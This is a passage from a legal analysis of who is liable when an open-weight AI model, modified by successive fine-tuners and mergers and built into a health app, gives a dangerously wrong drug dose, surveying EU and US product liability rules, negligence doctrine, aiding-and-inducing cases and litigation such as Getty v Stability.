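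The question remains open elsewhere. Judge Conway noted that courts had split over social media. A California state court had called Facebook more like a service, while a federal court had allowed product claims over particular features. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as part of a trend towards judging software by its function and design. But the ruling came before trial, and Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* reports that the case settled before the court reached the merits.

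Other courts may soon have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused, according to the National Law Review. In Florida, OpenAI faces three suits over a 2025 mass shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing in part that ChatGPT cannot be a product.

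D would make the same argument, and would add that a wrong dose is wrong information. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is a difficult precedent for the patient. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The patient would do better to criticise the app's design, for example by arguing that D could have checked every dose against a drug database or blocked the app from naming one. This approach could decide whether the case survives. It also shifts attention from the weights to the app, and so from A to D.

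### The European rules from 9 December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud, and counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

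The directive works through national laws, which member states have until the same date to pass, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country is late, its courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the patient generally could not enforce the directive itself against a private company.

A single chain can fall under both regimes. If A released its model in 2025 and D launched the app in January 2027, the new rules cover the app but not A's original weights. A substantially modified version is a new product with its own release date, and claimants have ten years from that date to sue.

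A claim under the directive is easier to prove than one under ordinary rules. A court must presume a defect, or its connection to the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning or by excluding liability in a contract, so the disclaimers in A's licence and D's terms of service would not defeat the patient's claim under the directive.

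A might object that weights are not software, but this argument looks weak, because the weights largely determine how the app behaves and the directive's definition of a component includes any intangible item built into a product. In support of the objection, A could point out that the directive excludes "mere source code" and the content of digital files, such as e-books, and that a file of weights does nothing until a program loads it.

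If A is outside the EU, the patient can also sue A's importer or authorised representative in the EU. A representative appointed under the AI Act might therefore be liable for A's product, though providers of most open-source models do not need to appoint one.

### Free software and the company that builds it in

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to a public repository does not make the activity commercial, but charging for it does, as does collecting users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. B and C are very probably exempt. The merge team's exemption is less certain because the team takes donations, which the directive does not mention.

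If A is a company, its position is different, because giving something away can still be commercial, as when a product is supplied in a sponsoring campaign. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service would have trouble claiming that the release had no business purpose. A university that published the same model for research could probably make that claim.

The exclusion does not cover finished commercial products. If D builds free software into its app, D is liable for the software's defects, while the person who supplied it non-commercially is not. D is therefore liable for any defects B and C introduced into the model, even though D cannot find B. This is the clearest rule in any of the texts for a chain like this one.

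D is liable under the directive because it made the app. A clinic that used D's app with its patients would also be running a modified model, but it would not be the manufacturer. Gomes therefore goes too far in describing the directive as making deployers of modified models liable.

### When a modifier replaces the original manufacturer

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. If product safety rules set a threshold for substantial changes, that threshold applies. A court that borrowed the European Commission's one-third compute threshold would readily find that neither B nor C had become a manufacturer. But that threshold determines who has duties under the AI Act, so a court could well decide it does not apply to compensation.

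Without such a threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

Suppose B is a company that sells the version without refusals. Under the first condition, A's carelessness could, oddly, make it easier to hold B responsible. If A's risk assessment predicted that people would remove the refusals, B's change is not substantial. If A never considered this, the change may well be substantial, which would make B the manufacturer. One of the directive's explanatory recitals would treat any change to the risk profile as substantial, but a recital cannot override the definition.

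A second difficulty is that, on a literal reading of the law, A could remain liable for substantial changes made by strangers, provided its own release was commercial. Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if a substantial modification within their control caused the defect. The definition of control includes authorising or consenting to other people's modifications, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model.

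The directive's recitals suggest a narrower reading. Their example of consent is a manufacturer of home appliances that agrees to let another company supply updates, which is much more specific than permission given to everyone. They also state that a manufacturer does not consent to someone connecting a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A licence goes further by expressly granting permission. A court would probably still hesitate to hold A liable for every model derived from its own, but no court has yet interpreted the new rules. A would be safer with a licence that forbids removing the refusals, since B's change would then clearly be unauthorised.

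If a court accepts that the changes were outside A's control, A must then show that the defect probably did not exist at release. Test results would help if they showed that C's merge gives dangerous answers far more often than the original does. They might not be enough, because even a few dangerous answers from the original could make a medical product defective.

A commercial modifier has a separate defence if the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. This defence suits a business that fits new seats in a car with faulty brakes. It rarely helps a business that modifies a model, because fine-tuning, merging or adding an adapter can affect any answer the model gives.

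### Two American bills

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026, would treat the developer of a "frontier" model as its manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model. The developer would have to prove that the alteration changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this was the proximate cause of the harm (a cause close enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility).

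Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration, and neither would any change that the developer knew or should have known its release would enable. Few changes to an open-weight model would therefore count. A should have known that its release would enable B to remove the refusals, and that people merge models, even if it could not have predicted C's particular merge.

The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm because they have nearly exclusive access to training data, test results and control mechanisms. This argument is persuasive when a company keeps the model on its own servers. With open weights, C and D can test the model themselves, and A no longer controls it. But A still knows more about the training data, and was the only one who could test the model before its release.

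The bill would also have courts consider whether a model's refusals were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning. Since nobody knows how to make the refusals in released weights robust, this could make almost any open-weight model look defective. Courts would take the state of the art into account, but meeting it would not be a complete defence.

The bill might not cover A's model. One of its two definitions of a frontier developer requires more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than A used. The other has no minimum and covers anyone who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of thought and could cause death or serious injury, among other harms, without meaningful human control. This second definition could cover A's model, and perhaps B's and C's versions. The bill has no exception for hobbyists.

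The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties or unreasonably dangerous defects. Developers would be strictly liable only for unreasonably dangerous defects, and not if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

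Under this bill, a deployer who substantially modifies an AI system, or intentionally misuses it, is liable as a developer. The modification must be deliberate and significant enough to change the system's purpose, function, design or use, and the developer must not have authorised or reasonably anticipated it. A change that only reduces risk does not count. A deployer who only licenses a system and runs it is normally not liable, and can ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is also a party and able to pay.

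The deployer loses that protection if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, and can then be liable to the same extent as the developer. This rule would help a patient who cannot find B, but it assumes that each system has one developer. If A is in court and can pay while B is missing, D could argue that a developer is already present. The patient could reply that D is also a developer, because D wrote the app and the app fits the bill's broad definition of an AI system.

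A newer proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### Where the rules disagree about A, B, C and D

| Rules | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state law | Depends on whether the original was defective and how the state treats foreseeable changes | Probably exempt from strict liability | Liable if the app is a defective product |
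| EU directive | Liable if the release was commercial and the weights were already defective, and perhaps for authorised changes | Outside the rules unless they act commercially | Liable for the whole app |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Manufacturer if the model is covered, unless A proves an unforeseeable alteration | Possibly manufacturers | Liable so far as its acts were a proximate cause |
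| AI LEAD Act | Liable for its own defects or carelessness | Probably developers | Developer of the app, and perhaps liable in B's place |

B probably counts as a developer under the AI LEAD Act, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who designs a system, and it treats fine-tuning as part of design. This is so even though removing the model's refusals isn't a substantial modification, since A could reasonably have anticipated it. C probably counts as a developer too, because C produced the merged model.

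D can be liable under all four sets of rules. The rules differ mainly in how they treat foreseeability, so whether A or B is liable can depend on where the patient sues. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, A remains the manufacturer because it should have foreseen B's change. Under the EU directive, a change that A foresaw in its risk assessment does not make B the manufacturer, but A may still have a defence because the defect arose later. A New York court might disregard whether A foresaw the change, at least when considering the model's design.

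Making A liable for foreseeable changes gives it a reason to prepare for them. But once the weights are public, almost every kind of modification is foreseeable, so foreseeability does little to separate A's responsibility from anyone else's. It would be fairer to ask whether A could have done something about the particular danger before release, though that is close to asking whether A was careless.

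### Small changes that add up

In the earlier example, ten modifiers in a row made small changes that together added twenty dangerous answers per hundred. Suppose the ten are companies and each makes the answers slightly shorter and more confident, so that no single change looks substantial.

The EU definition refers to "a modification", which suggests that a court should judge each change separately. On that reading, none of the ten becomes the manufacturer by modifying the model, and A can argue that the defect arose after release. But the definition also refers to the product's *original* performance and the manufacturer's *initial* risk assessment. A court could rely on those words to compare the tenth version with A's release rather than with the ninth version.

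The patient may not need to win that argument. A company that puts its own name or trademark on a product presents itself as the manufacturer, and the directive treats it as one. If the tenth company sells the model under its own brand, it is liable for the model's defects however little it changed. D would also be liable if it built the model into its app. The liability gap is widest when all ten modifiers are hobbyists and the patient downloads the tenth version directly, because nobody after A has acted commercially.

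The Future of Life Institute's bill would probably leave A as a manufacturer, because A could not easily prove that any one change was both substantial and the proximate cause. The AI LEAD Act is more favorable to A on this point. Its strict liability requires a defect at the time of sale or distribution, so the patient would have to show that A's original model was already defective.

Comparing the tenth version with the original is the better approach for commercial suppliers. It makes the tenth company partly liable for the work of nine others, but that is normal in product liability. A carmaker is liable for a car with defective brakes even if it bought the brakes from another company. The tenth company can also test the finished model before selling it.

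### Two harmless models and a harmful merge

Suppose C merges two models. One is a medical model that always asks for the patient's weight before naming a dose. The other is a cooking assistant trained to answer immediately, without asking questions. Both descend from A's model and are safe in normal use. The merged model retains the medical model's drug information but no longer asks for the patient's weight.

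For a drug that doctors give at 10 milligrams per kilogram, a 70-kilogram adult needs 700 milligrams and a 20-kilogram child needs 200. The merged model recommends that the child's parent give 700 milligrams, three and a half times the right dose.

The component-supplier rule protects the makers of both parent models because neither model was defective and neither maker helped C combine them. The EU directive leads to the same result, because a component's maker is liable only if the component itself was defective. The maker also has a defence if the problem came from the design of the larger product.

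C's merge is a stronger example of substantial modification than B's fine-tuning. It changed what both models did and created a hazard that neither had, and a risk assessment for a cooking assistant would be unlikely to include that hazard. If C sold the merge commercially in the EU, C would be the manufacturer. But C is a hobbyist, so the directive doesn't apply to C, and D is liable for building the merge into its app.

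The Future of Life Institute's bill is ambiguous about whether A or C is the manufacturer. If a court asks whether A should have known that its release would enable merging, A remains the manufacturer. If the court asks whether A could reasonably have foreseen a medical model that had stopped asking about weight, C probably becomes the manufacturer instead. The second question is fairer to A, because A could not have tested a combination that did not yet exist.

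Under the AI LEAD Act, A could argue that the merge was the sole cause. This would work if C counts as a deployer, since the bill's definition of substantial modification covers only changes by deployers. C might qualify by having run the model for personal use. Otherwise A would have to argue that its own release had no defect.

D could not plausibly claim that the defect was impossible to discover. The EU directive allows that defence only if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, and member states may restrict it further. D could have found the defect by asking the model for a child's dose and an adult's dose of the same drug.

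## When the first releaser is at fault for what others do

D was careless if it never asked the merged model for a child's dose. A may also have been careless, much earlier and in a different way. Negligence, the ordinary claim for injuries caused by carelessness, doesn't depend on whether a model is a product or whether its maker is in business, so the patient can bring it against anyone in the chain.

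The patient would have to show four things, each of which A can dispute: that A owed strangers a duty of care, that something about the release fell short of that duty, that A could have foreseen this kind of harm, and that A's failure still counts as a cause after what B, C and D did.

### Whether A owes strangers any care

A can owe the patient a duty of care without ever having dealt with them. In 1916, New York's highest court held in *MacPherson v. Buick* that a carmaker owed such a duty to a man who had bought his car from a dealer. In most US states today, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury owes reasonable care to the people it endangers. Publishing a model that others will adapt for medical advice plausibly creates such a risk.

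A would reply that other people created the danger, and that the law rarely obliges anyone to control strangers. A could cite *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which relatives of people killed with handguns accused the manufacturers of careless marketing. The same New York court found that the manufacturers owed them no duty, partly because the manufacturers were so remote from the shootings and partly because so many people could have sued.

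As with control, the patient has a stronger case arguing that A released an untested model than arguing that A failed to stop B, because a duty is much easier to establish when the complaint is about A's own conduct.

### What a careful developer would have done

American judges often weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, as Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

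cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose A expects its model and all the versions derived from it to injure three people, causing $1 million in harm to each. For $200,000, A could remove the refusals from a private copy, test it as a modifier's customers might use it, and fix a flaw that would otherwise cause one of the injuries. Skipping the test is careless, because it saves $200,000 but allows a $1 million injury. Withholding the weights would prevent all three injuries, but publishing is reasonable if the release is worth $50 million to its users. Publishing would be unreasonable if the model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of enabling a $100 billion catastrophe, because the expected loss would be $100 million, twice the benefit.

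Nobody has figures this good, and few juries would do the calculation. But it is much harder to prove that A was careless to release the weights at all than that A was careless to release them without testing.

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, lists fifteen possible precautions that the patient could draw on. They come from a 2024 workshop held by the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub, and include filtering the training data, testing for misuse, releasing a model in stages and giving guidance to people who build on it. A court may treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, but that evidence is not conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless. Judge Learned Hand held this in 1932 in a case about tugboats that went to sea without radios.

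Filtering the training data is the most promising precaution against some dangers. Casper and colleagues describe a method that took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. For A, that would be at most 35,000 hours on one H100 chip. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole technical field, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It does little to preserve simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests.

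None of this would have helped the patient much. A medical model has to contain information about drugs, and the same 700-milligram dose can be right for an adult and dangerous for a child. A could not have filtered out the dangerous information without removing the knowledge that makes the model useful to doctors.

A would also argue that the law cannot require refusals that survive fine-tuning, because nobody knows how to make them. That is right, but if A knew that the refusals wouldn't last, it can hardly claim that training the model to refuse was taking enough care. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should set stricter limits before an open release because they lose most of their controls afterwards. The Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote that framework, so the argument does not come only from critics of open models.

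### What A could foresee

A defendant does not have to foresee the exact sequence of events, only the general kind of harm. B's change was easy to foresee, because strangers had already published thousands of models without refusals.

People who release models have discussed this danger beforehand. In August 2022, two weeks before the public release of the image model Stable Diffusion, a Hugging Face engineer raised it in a group chat with staff of Stability AI, which had helped develop the model. He worried that someone would use the open model without its safeguards to generate "horrible things" and say that Stable Diffusion had made them. He was mainly concerned about the brand, but he had foreseen the misuse.

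A could also have foreseen that somebody would build a medical model on its weights and that the model would sometimes get a dose wrong. Srikumar and colleagues give Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama model, as an example of an adapted model, and they list patients among the users of AI applications.

The first releaser's best objection is that foreseeing a risk does not by itself make someone careless. Kitchen knife makers can foresee stabbings, but people don't generally consider them careless for selling knives.

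### Whether later acts break the link

To decide causation, a court asks whether the injury would have happened if A had been careful. It also asks whether the acts of B, C and D were so independent that it should stop holding A responsible. Lawyers call such acts a superseding cause.

Someone else's later carelessness often does not release the first actor from liability. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to catch him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's highest court held the station liable because the danger of the contest was that listeners would drive recklessly.

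A person or company may be liable even for harm that someone else causes by committing a deliberate crime. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an investigation firm had sold a woman's work address to a man who then went there and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court held that the firm owed her a duty of care because stalking was a foreseeable risk of selling such information. Under a similar rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, if the risk of someone else's act is what makes the defendant careless, that act does not free the defendant from liability, even if it is a crime.

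The health app is an easier case than either of these in one respect, because nobody in the chain wanted to hurt anyone. B removed the refusals deliberately, but that was the most predictable step. D's failure to test is a better candidate for a superseding cause. A could argue that it was entitled to rely on D to check the medical advice, because a business selling such advice has an obvious duty to do so. Courts are more willing to accept this argument when the later party knew of the particular danger and went ahead anyway. If D had seen the wrong doses and kept selling subscriptions, A's position would be much stronger.

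The first question is the harder one for the patient. If A's only failure was a thin model card, a fuller one might have changed nothing, because D probably read C's card, if it read any. If A should have withheld the weights, A could argue that B would have modified a competitor's model instead and that D would have sold much the same app. The patient can reply that the competitor's model might have given the right dose, but has to prove that it more likely than not would have.

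### Openness and the old immunity for charities

The first releaser might say that it gave the model away for the public good and should not have to pay for what strangers did with it. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that this defense has no basis in ordinary accident law. Critics of open-source AI have mostly disputed whether particular models qualify as open source, as though the label exempted developers from liability. Choi thinks this dispute misses the point, because liability should not depend on whether a model is open.

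Choi traces the supposed exemption for free code to charitable immunity, a doctrine that once protected hospitals and other charities from negligence claims. Judges worried that damages would drain money donated for the poor. An influential 1942 ruling, *Georgetown College v. Hughes*, rejected the doctrine in a case about a nurse struck by a hospital door, and most states later abandoned or restricted it. A charity could buy insurance, and a patient injured in a charity hospital is hurt just as badly as one injured in a private clinic. Choi similarly reasons that the public benefit of free code doesn't remove the usual reasons for requiring care.

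Choi's earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), compares donated code with donated food and blood. Judges did not treat a gift of bad food more leniently because it was charitable, but legislatures later created limited protections. A 1996 federal law, for example, protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. Many states also exempt blood suppliers from strict liability but still hold them liable for carelessness. On this view, people who publish model weights could get similar protection only from a statute, and it would probably have limits.

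The best reply from defenders of open release, which doesn't require claiming immunity, is that courts should consider its benefits when judging what care is reasonable. Tse and colleagues point out that outside researchers can audit open weights, that hospitals and other users can keep sensitive data on site, and that people can adapt a model for languages that large companies neglect. A developer who gives a model away earns little from these benefits but could face the full cost of any injury, so if courts counted only the injuries, developers would publish too little.

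In a related argument, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, warned the US government that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. That concern is reasonable for rules that restrict everyone in advance, but it has less force against a claim by an injured patient, whose loss isn't speculative.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because the due care Choi asks for already takes benefits into account. They disagree over who should judge whether a release was worth the risk, and how much a jury that has just heard from an injured patient will care about benefits to people outside the courtroom. The label "open" is a poor guide to a release's benefits or risks. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the choice between "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification, and note that large companies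 can use openness to entrench their power. A lab that publishes its weights, training data and test results gives the public more than one that publishes only its weights, and does more to help modifiers avoid mistakes.

### Aiding and inducing

A person can also be liable for another person's wrongdoing. Someone aids a wrong by knowingly giving substantial help to the person who commits it, and induces a wrong by actively encouraging it. Both require more than carelessness. In three recent decisions, the Supreme Court considered how these rules apply to companies that supply something useful to everyone, including criminals.

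The first case arose from an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and the relatives could identify no duty that required the companies to cut off customers after learning that those customers were misusing the service.

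In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government accused seven American gun manufacturers of aiding dealers who sold to drug cartels. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers. Mexico did not name these dealers or plausibly allege that the manufacturers knew who they were. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers broke the law and could have done more to stop them, but failing to act rarely counts as aiding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) includes long extracts from the ruling.

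Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), about a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to Dr. John Tate. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy was convicted because it sold him these amounts, gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, even though the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

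The third case was about copyright. The internet provider Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices in about two years, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook*, and record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against it. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict in March 2026. Cox would be liable only if it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The record companies therefore had to show that Cox had encouraged the piracy or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one without substantial lawful uses.

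Together the cases support a fairly clear rule. A supplier becomes liable for others' wrongdoing by encouraging it, by giving a known wrongdoer special help, or by supplying something with little lawful use. Supplying a general-purpose tool to everyone on the same terms is not aiding, even if the supplier knows that some people will misuse it and could do more to stop them.

The rule has limits. The Court interpreted a different body of law in each case, on terrorism, firearms or copyright. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that the Court built its copyright test partly from patent law, which has little to do with injured patients. Two justices in *Cox* agreed with the result but not the narrow test. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have kept other forms of liability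 for helping an infringer. Most important, the Court did not decide in any of the three cases what reasonable care requires. The gun manufacturers did not have to answer a negligence claim because Congress has largely protected them from such claims, but it has passed no such law for AI developers.

### Whom plaintiffs and authorities have pursued

Authorities have mostly gone after the people who run harmful services. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen "nudify" websites under California's unfair competition law. The sites turn photographs of clothed people into fake nude images and had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The suit named no company that had only developed an underlying image model.

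The EU ban on nudification apps, which the European Commission says began to apply in December 2026, is one of the AI Act's prohibited practices. These cover AI systems, so the ban binds anyone who puts such a system on the EU market or into service, or uses one professionally, even if the software is open source. It does not cover private individuals who use an app for personal purposes, because the Act does not count them as deployers. Someone who publishes only weights is probably also outside the ban, because the Act's recitals explain that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

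Private plaintiffs have sued the developers of base models. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reported that new plaintiffs had joined a case against SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, and Stability AI. The plaintiffs say that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. Of the cases discussed here, this one most nearly tests whether a base developer is responsible for deliberate abuse by strangers.

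In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists are suing four companies at different points along one chain. Stability and Runway helped to create Stable Diffusion, and the artists say that Midjourney and DeviantArt built image services on it. In 2024 Judge Orrick let the artists pursue a claim that Stability had induced copyright infringement by distributing the model, because they had plausibly alleged that it was built to a significant extent on copyrighted works and was designed to facilitate copying by its users. The artists may now also have to satisfy the stricter test from *Cox*. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new hearing date as 29 September 2027, so a ruling is some way off.

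EVOX, a company that licenses photographs of cars, is suing Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face in a similar case over about 104,000 pictures. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that the first three asked the court in October to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that EVOX had sued too late and that the model's images copied only a photographic "look".

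These copyright cases are weaker precedents for the patient than their long lists of defendants suggest. Copyright owners can accuse a developer of copying their work during training, which is the developer's own act. The patient has no such claim against A, because A's model affected the patient only through other people's use of it.

### Which versions Stability answered for

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability in London over Stable Diffusion. The court decided separately, for each version of the model and each way of obtaining it, whether Stability was responsible.

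Researchers at CompVis, a university group in Munich, led the work on the first version of Stable Diffusion, with help from Runway. Stability provided computing power and announced the release on its website, but the files for versions 1.1 to 1.4 appeared on CompVis's GitHub and Hugging Face pages. Getty pointed to emails in which Stability's founder called it "our" model. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith read this as the language of collaborators. She held that by linking to another group's download page, Stability only told people where to find the files.

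| Version | How users obtained it | Was Stability responsible for the release? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Download from CompVis's pages | No direct liability |
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Stability's hosted access | Yes, as Stability accepted |
| 2.0, 2.1 and most XL versions | Download or Stability's hosted access | Yes, as Stability accepted |
| 1.6 | Stability's hosted access only | Yes, as Stability accepted |

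This result came partly from Getty's express decision not to argue that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis. Without that argument, helping to develop the model was not enough to make Stability liable, and under English law even commissioning it would not have been enough. A claimant who wants to hold a funder or collaborator liable would need to claim joint liability from the start.

The judge then considered who controlled the images. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with distorted Getty watermarks because its training data included watermarked pictures. The judge rejected Stability's argument that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. People who downloaded the model could change it and had more control than users of the hosted service, but nobody was asking for a watermark. Only Stability had chosen the training data and could have removed the watermarked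 pictures.

She also distinguished watermarks from images of child abuse. Getty's own lawyers had told an appeal court that the people who prompt a model for such images commit the crime. The judge agreed, but did not accept that the same reasoning must apply to watermarks, which users never wanted.

A wrong dose is more like the watermark, since neither D nor the patient asked for it. This helps the patient's argument that whoever trained the model should be responsible. But the judge was considering trade marks and unmodified models. In the health app, B fine-tuned the model and C merged it, so the patient would first have to show whose training or merging produced the error.

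CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes a narrow win for Getty on trade marks, limited to old versions of the model, and a loss on copyright. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge let Getty appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

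### Are weights protected speech?

In the United States, A might also argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. American courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court let the law restrict code for what it does rather than for what it expresses.

Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is, because nobody can learn an idea directly from reading billions of numbers, although researchers do study published weights to learn how models work. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. That is sensible, because an official who can forbid publication in advance could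 use that power against a model whose answers the government dislikes.

A negligence claim differs because it comes after publication and requires proof of injury. The First Amendment can still limit damages, as it does in libel cases. But the patient is complaining about how the model behaved in a medical app, not about any opinion A expressed by releasing it. In the Character.AI case, the judge was not prepared to hold that even a chatbot's words were speech at that early stage.

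Free speech law also offers little protection to someone who intends to help with a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A has no such intent. The speech argument would therefore matter most for A if the government tried to ban or license its release, or if the patient claimed that publishing the weights was itself careless.

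### How strong is the case against A?

On these facts, A did not aid or induce anything. It offered the same weights to everyone, did not know B, and was several steps away from D. It would be different if A had lent computing power to B to remove the refusals, or had advertised the model to makers of nudify apps.

A negligence claim is more plausible, and its strength depends on where the error came from. In the earlier test of 100 questions about drug doses, A's original gave two dangerous answers and C's merge gave twenty. Even if both of A's errors survived in the merge, they account for only 10% of its dangerous answers. If the patient has no other evidence, A's original is probably not the source of the error, and the claim fails on causation.

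The patient can do better by asking A's original model the exact question that was asked in the app. If the original also gives the dangerous dose, the patient can argue that A would have found the error with an inexpensive test. A would then probably lose on foreseeability and perhaps on breach, although it could still blame D for not running the same test. If the original refuses or answers correctly, the patient has to argue that A should have prepared for B's and C's changes. In that case, keeping the weights private may be the only precaution that would have prevented the injury.

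### B and C are upstream too

B created a more specific risk than A did, by deliberately removing a safeguard and publishing the result. If A's original would not have given a dose, B's change is also easier to connect to the injury. But uncensored models have lawful uses, such as fiction and security research, and B did not know that anyone would use this one to treat patients. A jury would probably want to know whether B warned people that the refusals were gone. A warning is easy to give, and if B gave one that C ignored, B has a fair defence.

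A claim of aiding against B is weak because the patient's injury was an accident and B knew of no wrong to assist. The claim could be stronger if the harm were deliberate. A general model without refusals probably has enough lawful uses to pass the *Cox* test, but a model trained specifically to undress people in photographs may not. Custom work is closer to the morphine case. If B had altered a model to order for a customer who had explained a plan to defraud pensioners, B could not claim to have treated everyone alike.

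C had the best opportunity of the three to discover the problem. Nobody could test the merge before C made it, and C could have asked it a few dozen questions about doses in an afternoon. C also knew that one of the models was medical, so the risk of a dangerous answer about drugs was much more obvious to C than it had been to A. These facts make carelessness easier to prove against the hobbyist than against the company.

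C's statements on the model card could matter as much as the merge itself. If C wrote that the model was safe for patients, C gave a false assurance, and someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable when others reasonably rely on it and a person gets hurt. If C wrote that C had not tested the model and that nobody should use it for medical advice, D's decision to sell it as a health app would look far more like a superseding cause.

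On Choi's account of the law, being unpaid is not in itself a defence for C. But a 1997 federal statute protects volunteers for nonprofit organisations from most claims of ordinary negligence, so it might cover the merge team of five if they worked unpaid for a genuine nonprofit. It would not cover someone who publishes merges alone.

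## Tracing who changed a model, and what licences and hosting sites can do

To win against B or C, the patient has to show what each of them did to the model. The uploaders' descriptions may not be enough, because fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face have a listed parent model, and B, who is anonymous, has little reason to be candid. An investigator can instead look for traces of one model in another.

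Horwitz and colleagues want researchers to map all public models, drawing an arrow from each parent model to its child and labelling it with the change made. They propose training AI systems to infer missing arrows from the models' weights. Most methods of this kind have worked only in simplified settings. A patient who sues needs much less than a complete map, because they usually have only a few suspects.

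### Comparing weights

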